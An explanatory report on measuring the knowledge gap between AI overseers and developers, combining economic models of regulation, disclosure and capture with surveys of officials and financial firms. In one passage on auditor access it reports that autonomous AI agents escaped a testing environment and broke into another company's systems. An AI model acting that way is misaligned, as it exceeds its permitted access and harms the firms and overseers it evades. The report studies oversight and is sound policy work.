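# Measuring the knowledge gap between decision-makers and the AI systems they oversee

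## What the knowledge gap is and what a measure of it needs

The knowledge gap in AI oversight is the difference between what an overseer understands about an AI system and either what the best-informed party understands or what sound oversight would require. An overseer is anyone responsible for checking an AI system or its developer, such as a regulator, legislator, board member, manager or outside reviewer. The best-informed party is usually the developer, though not on every question. The gap matters because overseers decide whether to approve systems, restrict them, buy them or leave them alone, and they are more likely to decide badly when they misunderstand a system.

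Economists use the term information asymmetry when one party to a relationship has relevant facts that the other lacks, and they have built formal models of its consequences. The knowledge gap is broader, because an overseer can have every relevant document and still not understand them, and there are some facts about AI systems that nobody knows. A related term, the oversight gap, refers to the difference between the oversight a system needs and the oversight it gets, and ignorance is only one possible cause of a shortfall.

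### Who knows what

Developers start with the most knowledge of their AI systems. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on general-purpose AI, they know what data they used for training, what safety problems arose along the way and how their models did in internal tests. Developers never release much of this information, partly for reasons the review accepts as legitimate, such as protecting intellectual property and keeping models secure. The leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public. An outsider studying the best public model may therefore be studying a weaker system than the one the developer's staff use.

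Firms that buy AI systems and put them to work, often called deployers, know less than developers about the systems themselves but more about where and how they are used. *Information Flow* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's (NTIA) report on AI accountability, gives the example of an employer that relies on an AI system to help with hiring. The employer might need to know whether the people in the training data resemble its own applicants, and only the developer can tell it. NTIA also points out that developers may not know where and how customers use their systems, and may then make inaccurate claims about them or fail to mention limitations. A company that makes an image generator, for example, cannot do much about deepfakes at scale unless it learns how others have adapted the tool and what has gone wrong.

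Regulators and legislators depend on what companies tell them and on signals from the market. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) lists those signals for a released product: user reports, researchers' analyses, the product's entry into the market and scrutiny by competitors. A system that a developer uses only internally produces none of these signals, so regulators have no independent way to learn that it exists or what it can do.

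Independent researchers can often query a public model but cannot build a comparable one to check a developer's technical claims. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. The people affected by an AI system know the least and, as NTIA points out, may not even know that one is being used.

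### Access, expertise and open questions

Overseers can know too little because they lack access, because they lack expertise, or because nobody has yet found the answer. Access is permission to examine documents, the model itself and internal test results, and to talk to staff. Expertise is the ability to interpret that information.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) illustrates what full access would involve. Besides the AI systems, auditors would get records of computing use, incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes and decision logs, and they could interview staff about whatever the documents leave out. Actual access can be much narrower. In 2026 autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only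 external investigation, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and worked through seven questions agreed in advance. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report, and the researchers could not query the main model involved in the breach, a limit that more expertise would not have removed.

Missing expertise is a different problem, because people already have the information but can't interpret it properly. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of how data scientists used popular interpretability tools, which estimate how much each input contributed to a model's prediction. The charts often gave the data scientists a false sense of security, and they over-trusted and misused the tools, even though the output was meant for technical people like them. It would be a mistake, then, to assume that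 all developers have expertise and all officials lack it, or that a company closes the gap by handing over more charts.

There are also facts about AI systems that nobody knows yet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study of language models that researchers had further trained to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard benchmarks as more reliable models. Even a developer's own staff, with complete access and every relevant skill, would have seen nothing wrong in those scores. More generally, as of February 2026, researchers often could not trace how a given input led to a given output, and developers could not always predict what behaviours would emerge when they trained a new model.

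These causes need different remedies. A disclosure rule can supply missing access, hiring and training can supply expertise, and only research can help with what nobody yet knows. Any of these causes can produce a low score when a regulator is tested, so a measure that gives only the score is of limited use to anyone who wants to raise it.

The amount of understanding that overseers gain from a given level of access also varies. Goyal and colleagues simulated audits with small neural networks, called probes, and varied the depth of a probe's access to the audited model, the number of queries it could make and its size. When the task was to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people, extra queries and a larger probe improved the audit more than deeper access did. When the task was to catch a developer passing off the model's response to one input as its response to another,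 depth of access was decisive. Both experiments used small classifiers trained for the purpose, and a probe's size is a poor proxy for a human auditor's skill. Still, the results are a reason to be careful with any indicator that measures only what overseers are allowed to see.

### A gap between groups and a gap to the truth

In an invented example, developers and regulators take the same test of 100 factual questions about an AI system. Developers answer 60 correctly and regulators answer 55. The groups are only 5 points apart, but regulators get 45 questions wrong. Even if they closed the gap with developers, they would still get 40 wrong.

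Each group lacks *at least* 40% of the answers, because some of its correct answers will be lucky guesses. If the questions are true-or-false, a person who knows nothing scores about 50%. If people either know an answer or guess at random, someone who knows a share *k* of the answers has an expected score of *k* + (1 − *k*)/2. The developers' score of 60% would then correspond to knowing 20% of the answers, and the regulators' 55% to knowing 10%. Developers would know twice as much as regulators, though neither group would know much.

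The difference of 5 points also doesn't show which things each group knows. If we ignore guessing and treat each group as giving one joint answer per question, the regulators' 55 correct answers might all be among the developers' 60. Regulators would then have nothing to teach developers, and neither group could answer the other 40 questions. But the two sets might share as few as 15 questions, in which case regulators would know 40 things that developers do not, and the groups together could answer all 100. NTIA's observation that developers often don't know how their own products are used is a reason to look for this kind of complementary knowledge. Two averages can't show it, so a study has to report results for each question.

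Which gap matters depends on the concern. If a company might mislead its regulator, the gap between what the two know matters because it limits how much the regulator can catch. But agreement between the groups is not reassuring when the concern is that everyone has misjudged a system, and it may even be a bad sign if regulators learned what they know from the company.

A measure can also compare what decision-makers know with what sound oversight requires, which is less than the whole truth. The employer with the hiring tool needs to know about the population the tool was trained on, but not the details of the network's architecture. Someone has to decide which facts oversight requires, and no purely statistical procedure can settle that choice. Officials will look less informed against a long list of technical details than against a short list of facts about harms and use.

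### What a good measure needs

Comparing groups requires asking them all the same questions. A survey by Smith and colleagues comes close to this. Between October 2025 and April 2026, they surveyed 250 end-users of generative AI, 94 people who build AI products and 56 policymakers or policy advisers. Everyone rated the importance of 13 transparency features, such as source citations and independent audits, and said whether each was available in an AI tool they used. Only 28% of end-users thought current practice reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers.

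The comparison is much more informative about satisfaction than about knowledge, because nobody checked whether the features were really there. For example, a policymaker who wrongly believes that a tool has passed an independent audit makes the measured shortfall smaller. The researchers also left "unsure" answers out of their availability figures, which is reasonable for their purpose, but those answers would be among the most interesting in a study of ignorance. They recruited most of the end-users and builders through an online platform and most of the policymakers through personal networks, so the groups may differ in more than their jobs.

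A measure of knowledge therefore needs answers that someone can check. The simulated audits by Goyal and colleagues have such answers. For the fairness task, they trained 1,650 small models whose true disparities they could calculate, then compared each estimate with the true value. They say the method is for a researcher in a controlled setting who already has the correct answers. Any factual test of overseers has the same limitation. Its questions can cover only what somebody has already found out, so it can detect missing access and missing expertise but reveals little about the open questions, where the worst surprises may lie.

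Forecasts partly avoid this problem, because nobody knows the answer when the question is asked and later events supply it. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts in industry, academia and policy, who all answer the same questions. The median expert expected, for instance, that AI would account for 7% of US electricity use by 2030. But the panel covers trends in AI as a whole, and someone could forecast electricity use well while knowing nothing about the system they oversee. Its members were also chosen as experts, so they may not resemble the officials and managers who oversee AI systems.

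The gap needs to be measured repeatedly because the AI systems keep changing. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, by April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability. Politico spoke to eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, and only Germany's confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic about the model, which it had not been able to test directly. By September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing a successor, Mythos 5. But according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), ENISA would not get the newer Mythos 5.1, and a person familiar with the matter said that the British institute did not have it either. A single survey in either month would have been misleading about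 who was ahead.

When a measure is repeated, its questions must stay comparable. Each round of the expert panel has a theme. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* explains that the fourth round dealt with AI research and development and its effect on technology companies. If scores fell from one round to the next, the panel might have become worse informed or the questions might have become harder.

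The last requirement, and the hardest to meet, is that the measure be linked to the quality of decisions. An official may fail a quiz and still regulate well with good advisers, or pass it and still defer to the company. One approach is to vary what people know and observe what they choose. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) does this with users of AI systems, giving them more or less information about a system's quality in a market that contains poor ones. The design works poorly for regulators because they make few decisions, each takes a long time, and people may dispute for years whether a given decision was right.

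Understanding is hard to observe, so much of the evidence consists of proxy indicators, which count something else in its place, such as the number of specialist staff. These counts are inexpensive and easy to repeat, but they can stop reflecting the understanding they are meant to indicate. For example, it is easy to count model cards, the short documents that developers publish about their models. But an audit of more than 32,000 model cards, cited by Smith and colleagues, found that the information in them was often lacking and uneven.

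Repeated searches, the latest in December 2026, found no standard index of the knowledge gap. The closest candidates measure other things. The *AI Index*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, tracks the technology. Its 2026 edition describes a widening gap, but between what AI can do and how prepared people are to manage it. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) grades the content of policies. One item rates how fully a policy considers the need for non-experts to understand AI systems, from no consideration to a comprehensive framework. A country could earn the top mark even if none of its officials understood the explanations its policy requires.

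A single index might not even be desirable. Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and one of the AI Index's creators, warned in Stanford HAI's *How Do Governments Track and Understand AI?* (2020) that anyone with only one performance score is likely to get something wrong. His example was a facial recognition system that performs reasonably well overall but oddly badly on one group of people. Similarly, a regulator with a respectable average score could know a lot about hiring software but almost nothing about models that find security flaws.

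Existing measures are partial. They consist mainly of surveys and tests of officials and firms, experiments on how people judge AI systems, and records of what developers disclose. Counts of staff and other resources, indicators from inside the companies, and case studies of particular reviews cover some of what these miss.

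## Theory: why an overseer who knows less oversees less well

Better-informed overseers should make better decisions, but how much better depends on what they are deciding and what the party they oversee wants. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly in insurance, employment and the regulation of monopolies. Their models explain why overseers who know less get worse results, and a few describe how an overseer can do fairly well without knowing much.

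### A regulator and a developer

In a principal-agent problem, one party (the principal) depends on another (the agent) that has different interests and knows more. A regulator that wants companies to release only safe AI systems is a principal, and an AI developer is its agent, even though the regulator does not employ it. Both want to avoid a disaster. But the developer earns money from a release and may not bear all the harm if something goes wrong, so it will sometimes want to release a system that the regulator would stop.

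The regulator's difficulty comes partly from hidden information, which is facts that the developer has and the regulator lacks, such as the result of an internal test in which a model helped to write malware. It also comes from hidden action, which is conduct that the regulator can't observe, such as how hard the developer's staff looked for faults of that kind. A regulator could read every test report in the company's files and still not know whether a short list of faults means that the system is safe or that the staff didn't search hard enough.

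A knowledge gap can also open after the parties have agreed terms. *Mechanism Design and Post-Contractual Hidden Knowledge* (Rasmusen, 2005) describes the textbook case, in which both sides know the same things when they sign a contract, and then the agent alone learns something before it acts. A developer that obtains a licence before it trains a model is in this position, because its staff will be the first to see what the model can do. Anyone who measured the gap on the day the licence was granted might find none.

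If a principal could observe an agent's effort, it could offer a fixed fee for the effort it wants. Otherwise it has to reward results, which also depend on luck. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) gives an example in which the principal may sensibly pay more for a worse result. The agent's effort can be anything from 0 to 0.9, and luck adds either 0 or 1. A result of 1.0 can come only from a lucky agent who made no effort, and a result of 0.1 only from an unlucky agent who made a little. Similarly, a developer that reports no faults may have built an excellent system or may not have looked for any, and a regulator that rewards clean reports encourages both.

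### An approval decision

Suppose a regulator must approve or reject AI systems, one in ten of which is dangerous. In this invented example, approving a safe system has a value to society of 20, approving a dangerous one has a value of −100, and rejecting any system has a value of 0. A regulator that approves everything gets 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8 per system on average. A regulator that knew which systems were dangerous would approve only the safe ones and get 0.9 × 20 = 18. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth 10 per system, and paying more than that for it would be a mistake.

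Now suppose the regulator has a test that is right with probability *a*, whether the system is safe or dangerous. If the regulator follows the test, it approves a share *a* of the safe systems and a share 1 − *a* of the dangerous ones. It gets 18*a* − 10(1 − *a*), or 28*a* − 10, which is more than 8 only if *a* is above about 0.64.

| How often the test is right | Value of following it | Value of the better policy (follow it or approve everything) |
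|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 8 |
| 60% | 6.8 | 8 |
| 70% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 80% | 12.4 | 12.4 |
| 90% | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| 100% | 18 | 18 |

The 60% test is useless because dangerous systems are rare. A bad result raises the chance of danger only from 10% to about 14%, and with these payoffs approval is the better choice unless that chance is above one in six (about 17%).

The "test" in the table can also be the regulator's own judgement, in which case narrowing the knowledge gap may not improve decisions. Training that takes officials from 50% to 60% accuracy makes no difference if they rightly ignore their own judgement in both cases, whereas going from 80% to 90% is worth 2.8 per system. Officials also need to know how good their judgement is. If they are right 60% of the time but act as if they were right 90% of the time, they get 6.8, less than they would get by knowing nothing and approving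 everything.

Ignorance can also make a regulator too strict when the stakes are higher. If a dangerous system causes a loss of 500 rather than 100, approving everything loses 32 per system, so an ignorant regulator should reject everything and get 0. Perfect knowledge is now worth 18 per system, all of it from safe systems that the regulator would otherwise have blocked.

A good objection is that a regulator may not need this knowledge if the law makes developers pay for harm. Suppose, in the earlier version where a dangerous system costs 100, that a developer earns 15 from any release, knows whether its system is dangerous, and must pay the full 100 if it releases a dangerous one. It will release only safe systems, and society gets 18, as much as with a perfectly informed regulator. Nobody in government has to understand the system before release, though courts must be able to recognise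 the harm and trace it to the developer.

Liability also gives developers a reason to test. A developer that could not tell its dangerous systems from its safe ones would release them all and expect to make 15 − 10 = 5 on each. If it could tell, it would release only the safe ones and expect to make an average of 0.9 × 15 = 13.5 per system, so it would pay up to 8.5 per system to find out.

But liability works only if courts can catch developers and collect what they owe. Dangerous releases are profitable if fewer than 15% of them lead to a payment. They are also profitable for a company with total assets of 12, because it can't lose more than that. Liability is therefore weakest against harms too large for any company to pay for, which is also where a mistaken approval does the most harm.

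### What private information costs a regulator

*Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (Baron and Myerson, 1982) studies how to regulate a monopoly when only the firm knows its costs. The regulator asks the firm for its costs and sets the price and a subsidy according to the answer. Since the firm would exaggerate its costs if it gained by doing so, Baron and Myerson looked for the best policy under which it never gains by misreporting and never has to run at a loss. To get honest answers, the regulator has to let an efficient firm keep some extra profit, known as an informational rent.

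In the lecture notes *Module 3*, Georgiadis derives the rent in a later version of the problem by the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole. In this version, the regulator can see the firm's accounts but not how efficient the firm could be or how hard it is trying. An invented example with the same structure shows where the rent comes from.

A government pays a developer to run a programme of safety tests. Without any savings, the programme costs an efficient developer 16 million and an inefficient one 20 million, and the two kinds are equally common. Either kind can cut its costs, but each further cut takes more effort. Saving 4 million takes effort that the developer values at 1 million, and saving 8 million takes effort that it values at 4 million. If the government knew which kind the developer was, it would ask for savings of 8 million and pay the remaining costs plus 4 million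 for the effort. An efficient developer would receive 12 million and an inefficient one 16 million, an average of 14 million.

When the government can't tell efficient developers from inefficient ones, an efficient developer can claim to be inefficient. It then only has to cut its costs to 12 million, which takes effort worth 1 million, but it still receives 4 million for effort, so it gains 3 million. To make telling the truth equally profitable, the government has to pay a developer that admits to being efficient 3 million more, which raises the average payment to 15.5 million.

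The government can do better by asking less of the inefficient developer. If it requires savings of only 4 million from that developer and pays 1 million for the effort, an efficient developer gains only 1 million by pretending to be inefficient. The government now pays the inefficient developer 17 million and the efficient one 13 million, an average of 15 million. It accepts some waste from the inefficient developer in order to pay less rent to the efficient one. Not knowing which developer is which costs the government 1 million on average, half in rent and half in waste, so it should pay at most 1 million for an audit that would reveal this.

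This way of thinking measures the loss a knowledge gap causes, which a quiz score can't do. But the loss varies a great deal with the circumstances. *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Demand* (1988) deals with a firm that knows more than its regulator about what customers want. If each extra unit costs more to make than the one before, the regulator can get the firm to use its private knowledge entirely for the public's benefit. If each extra unit costs less, the regulator gets no benefit from what the firm knows, and the best it can do is set one price regardless of demand.

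Simple rules sometimes do well. Many regulators have no power to pay subsidies, and Amador and Bagwell (2022), in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, found conditions under which the best policy for such a regulator is just a cap on the price. The regulator never has to learn the firm's actual costs, although the best cap sometimes drives the highest-cost firms out of the market. An AI regulator could, by analogy, cap the rate of some harmful output and let developers work out how to stay below it. It would still need to measure that output reliably, which can be harder than observing a price. A cap on errors that relied on standard benchmarks, for example, would have let through the warm-sounding language models described earlier.

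### Advice from an interested party

The simplest way for a regulator to learn about an AI system is to ask the developer. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) works out how much the regulator can learn this way when the developer can't prove what it says and loses nothing by exaggerating. Economists call such statements cheap talk.

In the standard example, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Say it represents how widely people can safely use a system, from laboratory use only (0) to no restrictions (1). The developer knows the number. The regulator wants to set permissions at that number, while the developer wants them higher by *b*, the bias. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the permissions set and those it wanted.

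Fully honest reporting can't last. If the regulator believed every report and *b* were 0.1, a developer with a true value of 0.5 would report 0.6. The regulator would learn to subtract 0.1, the developer would add more, and the exact numbers would become meaningless. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) shows that vaguer statements can still be credible. With a bias of 0.1, the developer can credibly say whether the value is above or below 0.3. The regulator then sets the permission at the middle of the stated range, 0.15 or 0.65. A developer with a true value of exactly 0.3 would like a permission of 0.4, halfway between the two, so it has no reason to prefer either statement. Developers below 0.3 prefer the lower permission, and those above prefer the higher one.

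There can be more than two ranges if the bias is small. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) derives the rule for the boundaries between them: *θ*ₙ₊₁ = 2*θ*ₙ − *θ*ₙ₋₁ + 4*b*. Each range is therefore 4*b* longer than the one below it. When *b* reaches 1/4, the second range would have to be longer than the first by 1, the length of the whole scale. That leaves no room for a first range, so the developer's advice is worthless. The figures below, calculated from this rule, show the most that a regulator can learn. The last column gives the reduction in the regulator's average squared error compared with hearing nothing.

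| Bias (*b*) | Different statements the regulator can believe | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0% |

Because the ranges get longer towards the top of the scale, the regulator learns more from admissions than from reassurances. With a bias of 0.1, "below 0.3" narrows the possibilities much more than "above 0.3". The developer's lack of credibility hurts the developer too, because in this model both sides do better when more information gets through. A developer would therefore welcome a way to make itself believable.

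These figures are a maximum, since there is always another stable outcome in which the developer says anything and the regulator ignores it. The cutoff at 1/4 is specific to this example. Blume and colleagues found that some communication is possible with biases up to 1/2 if messages occasionally get garbled. A regulator that knows about the garbling treats a low report as a possible error and sets a slightly higher permission. This is closer to what the developer wanted, so the developer has less reason to exaggerate.

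The approval decision is a harsher case. If a developer wants a "yes" whether or not its system is dangerous, the regulator should give its unsupported word no weight, as Wolitzky notes of any adviser who always wants the same one of two actions. Yet even this developer may give a useful answer to a different question. Wolitzky describes a seller with two products and a customer who will buy at most one. The seller doesn't mind which one it sells, so it can honestly say which is better. In the example, this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and leaves the customer better off. A regulator might likewise ask which of two models it should examine more closely. The answer is believable only if the developer has no favourite. A developer that earns most of its revenue from one model will probably point to the other.

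A regulator can also consult a second informed adviser. If both advisers know the truth, and the regulator can respond to any disagreement with a decision that both dislike, neither gains by lying as long as the other is honest. Wolitzky warns that there may be no single decision bad enough for both. Another problem for AI is that few outsiders know as much about a system as its developer.

### When silence is bad news

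Regulators can learn much more from facts that a developer can prove. Suppose ten developers each have a different whole-number safety score from 1 to 10, which they can publish or withhold but not falsify. If none published, the regulator would assume each had the average score of 5.5, so the developer with a 10 would publish. The remaining nine average 5, so the developer with a 9 would publish too, and so on until only the developer with a 1 is left. The regulator can then infer that developer's score even if it is withheld.

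Milgrom (1981) imagined a salesman with several pieces of data about a product, who may conceal any of them but can't misreport them, and pointed out that a regulated firm is in the same position with its regulator. If reporting costs nothing and the buyer can detect that something is missing, the buyer should assume that the missing facts are very unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to report everything. Economists call this result unravelling, and the other usual reference for it is Grossman (1981), *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*. In theory, then, a regulator could learn everything the firm knows without any inspectors, by banning lies and being suspicious of gaps.

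In practice each of the conditions can fail. Publishing may harm a developer, for instance by helping its competitors. If that harm is equivalent to losing two points for each of the ten developers, the unravelling stops halfway. Those with scores of 6 or more still publish, but the developer with a 5 would end up with 3 by publishing, which is no better than the average of the five who stay silent.

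A developer may also have an innocent reason for silence. Suppose that half of all developers never ran the test and can't prove that they didn't, and that all scores are equally likely. Developers with scores of 1 to 4 can stay silent and pass as untested, and the regulator's best estimate of a silent developer's score is about 4.6. If an inspector might later find a record of the test, a developer that expects a poor score is better off not running it. A rule that punishes concealment but doesn't require testing could therefore leave everyone knowing less.

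The condition that the regulator can detect withholding is especially doubtful for AI systems that a developer uses only internally, because a regulator that doesn't know a system exists can't treat the developer's silence about it as a bad sign. The regulator must also be able to understand what it receives. If it can't tell a rigorous test from a weak one, a developer with a good system gains little by publishing the rigorous one. The incomplete model cards mentioned earlier suggest that at least some of these conditions fail for AI.

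Good developers who cannot prove their quality may stop trying to offer it. Milgrom mentions the economist George Akerlof's used-car market, where owners of good cars keep them if prices are too low. The market experiment with poor AI systems addresses the same concern with AI users.

Even complete and honest disclosure may not help much if the developer chose the test. Wolitzky contrasts cheap talk with Bayesian persuasion, a model in which the better-informed side commits in advance to what it will report. In the version of the approval example where a dangerous system causes a loss of 500, a regulator who knew nothing would reject every system. Of 1,000 systems, 900 are safe and 100 are dangerous. The developer designs a test that all the safe systems and 35 of the dangerous ones pass, and it always publishes the result.

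The regulator understands the test perfectly. It calculates that approving the 935 systems that pass is worth 900 × 20 − 35 × 500 = 500, slightly better than rejecting them, so it approves them all. It gets 0.5 per system, compared with 18 under perfect knowledge. Nobody has lied or withheld a result, and testing the officials on the published facts would reveal no knowledge gap. To do better, the regulator would have needed the power to choose a different test.

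### Information capture

Regulatory capture occurs when special interests turn regulation to private ends. Bribery is the crudest method. *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, von Knebel's policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, also lists campaign donations, the prospect of jobs in industry, and the subtler effects of status, friendship and seeing companies as part of one's own group. Another form, information capture, occurs when a regulator comes to depend on facts that companies supply. It can happen even to officials who are honest and have no wish to please anyone.

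Companies can cause a knowledge gap by sending officials too little information or too much. If officials see only the evidence that favours approval, and can't check it or look elsewhere, their decisions will favour approval. Sending too much was the main concern of the legal scholar Wendy Wagner when she wrote about information capture in 2010. Suppose an official has time to read 200 pages. If the company sends a 200-page file in which ten pages matter, the official reads all ten. If it sends 2,000 pages with the same ten among them, and the official can't tell which to read, a random 200 will include only one of the ten on average. Because more disclosure can leave an official knowing less, there is reason for caution about any indicator that counts the pages or documents companies hand over.

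As von Knebel explains, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss distinguished two degrees of capture in 2013. Strong capture leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation. Under weak capture, regulation still helps the public, but much less than it could.

The approval example, with the harm from a dangerous system set back to 100, can show both strong and weak capture. Without a regulator, developers release everything and society gets 8 per system. Suppose a regulator costs 1 per system to run. If it sees only favourable evidence and approves everything, society gets 7, which is less than with no regulator, so the capture is strong. If the developers' evidence allows it to catch half of the dangerous systems while approving all the safe ones, society gets 13 − 1 = 12. This is more than with no regulator but less than the 17 society would get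 with a fully informed one, so the capture is weak. In both cases the regulator may be honestly doing its best with the evidence it has.

The political scientist Nolan McCarty has modelled a legislature's decision about whether to set up an agency to regulate an industry so complex that nearly all the expertise is inside it. The agency would have to rely on the firms for information, and its policies would tend to favour them. The more complex the industry, the weaker the case for setting up the agency. McCarty's model is about complex industries in general, such as finance, but von Knebel describes AI similarly, saying that the necessary expertise is almost entirely inside the companies that regulators are supposed to oversee.

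Regulators could narrow the gap by borrowing experts from industry, but this risks giving industry too much influence over them. Von Knebel reports mixed evidence. Some studies find that companies prefer to hire officials who were tougher than average, which would give officials a reason to be competent rather than lenient. Other evidence suggests that commissioners who later work in industry become more supportive of it in their final year of office. Advisory groups can also be unbalanced. Four of the 52 members of the European Union's expert group on AI ethics were ethicists, and critics blamed industry's influence when the group dropped its proposed red lines on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens.

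Borrowed expertise makes the knowledge gap especially hard to measure. A regulator that takes ten engineers on loan from an AI company will look better on a count of specialist staff and probably on a test of technical knowledge. But if the engineers all return after a year and the regulator has trained none of its own staff, it may end up more dependent on the company than before. Von Knebel mentions a less risky approach by Canada's energy regulator, which pays non-profit groups and individuals outside the industry to prepare evidence for its hearings. This gives officials a second source of information that would not appear in a staff count.

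### What the models cannot tell us

None of these models can show how large the knowledge gap is, because the accuracy of the regulator's test, the developer's bias and the share of developers that have run a test are all inputs. Their values matter a great deal. Under the same formula, a regulator should ignore its own judgement if its accuracy, *a*, is 60%, but rely on it if *a* is 90%.

Researchers also can't infer what a regulator knows from its decisions. A regulator that approves every system might know that it is ignorant and be following the best policy available to it. It might have been misled by selected evidence. Or it might be well informed and have received only safe systems. To tell these cases apart, a researcher could give officials a set of systems with known faults and record which ones they approve and how confident they are. This would be slow, and much more expensive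 than asking officials how well they think they understand AI, and they might not agree to it.

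## Surveys in which officials and firms rate their own understanding

The easiest way to estimate a knowledge gap is to ask overseers how well they understand AI. This self-reported understanding takes a few seconds to collect and needs no answer key. It can show where people feel unprepared and sometimes why, but it is much weaker evidence of what they know.

### Local officials in the United States

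*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) asked elected officials in US counties, municipalities and townships about their own understanding of AI. CivicPulse, a non-profit polling organisation, drew random samples of officials from places with more than 1,000 residents. It collected 524 complete responses in 2022 and 504 in 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two rounds.

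The officials rated their agreement with the statement "Currently, if I had to make decisions about AI in my ...". They had five options, from strongly disagree to strongly agree, and could not answer "don't know". Across both rounds, 52% felt inadequately informed and 30% felt adequately informed. Another passage of the paper gives 54% instead of 52%, a difference smaller than the sampling error alone, which is about 3 points either way.

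The question is better than a general one about understanding AI because it ties the answer to decisions the official might face. But officials had to imagine those decisions. One may have pictured a chatbot that answers questions about parking permits, and another the use of facial recognition by the police. Most officials (57%) thought it unlikely that their local government would have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and about 30% thought it likely.

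The officials who matter most for oversight are those who expect to make decisions but don't feel adequately informed. The totals don't show how many there are. The share could be anywhere from zero, if the 30% who felt informed are the same people as the 30% who expected to make decisions, to 30%, if the two groups don't overlap. Hatz and colleagues break the answers down by party and year, but those breakdowns don't show the overlap either.

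The share of officials who answer "don't know" to other questions is a possible second indicator. When Hatz and colleagues asked how AI would affect the local community between 2025 and 2050, 20% of officials did not know its effect on inequality, and 21% did not know its effect on bias and discrimination. The paper reports higher rates for effects beyond the local community: 22% for the US economy, 24% for the chance of a war between great powers and 26% for international conflicts. These higher figures may be unreliable, because the paper also states that officials could not choose "don't know" for questions about effects beyond their own area.

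Even a reliable "don't know" rate is hard to interpret when the question is about the future. Nobody knows what AI will do to inequality by 2050, so a well-informed official might choose "don't know" while a badly informed one gives a confident forecast. Surveys would reveal more by asking about something with a known answer, such as whether the official's own police department already uses facial recognition.

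The survey is best treated as a historical baseline because it predates the AI agents that companies and governments now use. Its results also don't necessarily apply to state or federal officials. No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have put the same statement to legislators, civil servants or judges. The nearest recent poll, reported in Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026), asked 40 members of the Ohio legislature six anonymous questions in March 2026 about their use of AI and their views on policy. Most used AI in their legislative work and thought it made them more efficient, but the responses showed confusion about how to regulate it and who should do so. Use is a poor guide to understanding, since a legislator could draft letters with a chatbot every day and know nothing about how its developer tests it.

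### Financial firms in the United Kingdom

Companies that buy and use AI systems also oversee them, and British financial firms have rated their own understanding for their regulators. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) surveyed firms about AI in 2019, 2022 and 2024, and ran a fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), in July 2026.

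In the Bank of England and FCA's 2026 survey, 86% of the 196 firms that responded used AI. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary, 77% relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built themselves, but only 24% did so for systems from outside suppliers. For those, most relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts instead. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 81% relied on assurances and contracts for highly material outside systems, meaning those whose potential impact the firm rated as high.

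A firm in this position is like a regulator that can rely only on a developer's own claims, except that the firm's contract may make the supplier pay for false assurances. This protection has the same weaknesses as liability in general.

The difference between 77% and 24% is more reliable than either figure alone. Firms may have had very different ideas of what counts as deep technical understanding, but a firm with a generous standard would probably apply it to both its own systems and its suppliers'. Firms may still overstate their understanding more for their own systems, since they can't blame a supplier for gaps in it, but that bias would have to be very large to explain a 53-point difference.

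Firms may understand their AI models poorly mainly because they lack access to information from suppliers, rather than expertise. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), from a forum of regulators and industry experts, record concerns that firms have little information about how suppliers design their models, how the models' performance changes and when updates are due. Suppliers often make changes at short notice, so a bank that understood a model in March might no longer understand it in June.

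A third of the systems that firms reported in 2024 came from outside the firm. In 2026, 39% did, as did 53% of the highly material systems. This shift can widen the knowledge gap even if firms understand each kind of system as well as before. As a rough illustration, suppose that a firm has a 77% chance of deeply understanding each system it built and a 24% chance for each one it bought. It would deeply understand about 59% of its systems if a third came from outside, and about 56% if 39% did. If 53% of its highly material systems came from outside, it would deeply understand about 49% of those. The survey percentages refer to firms rather than systems, so these results are not estimates for the industry.

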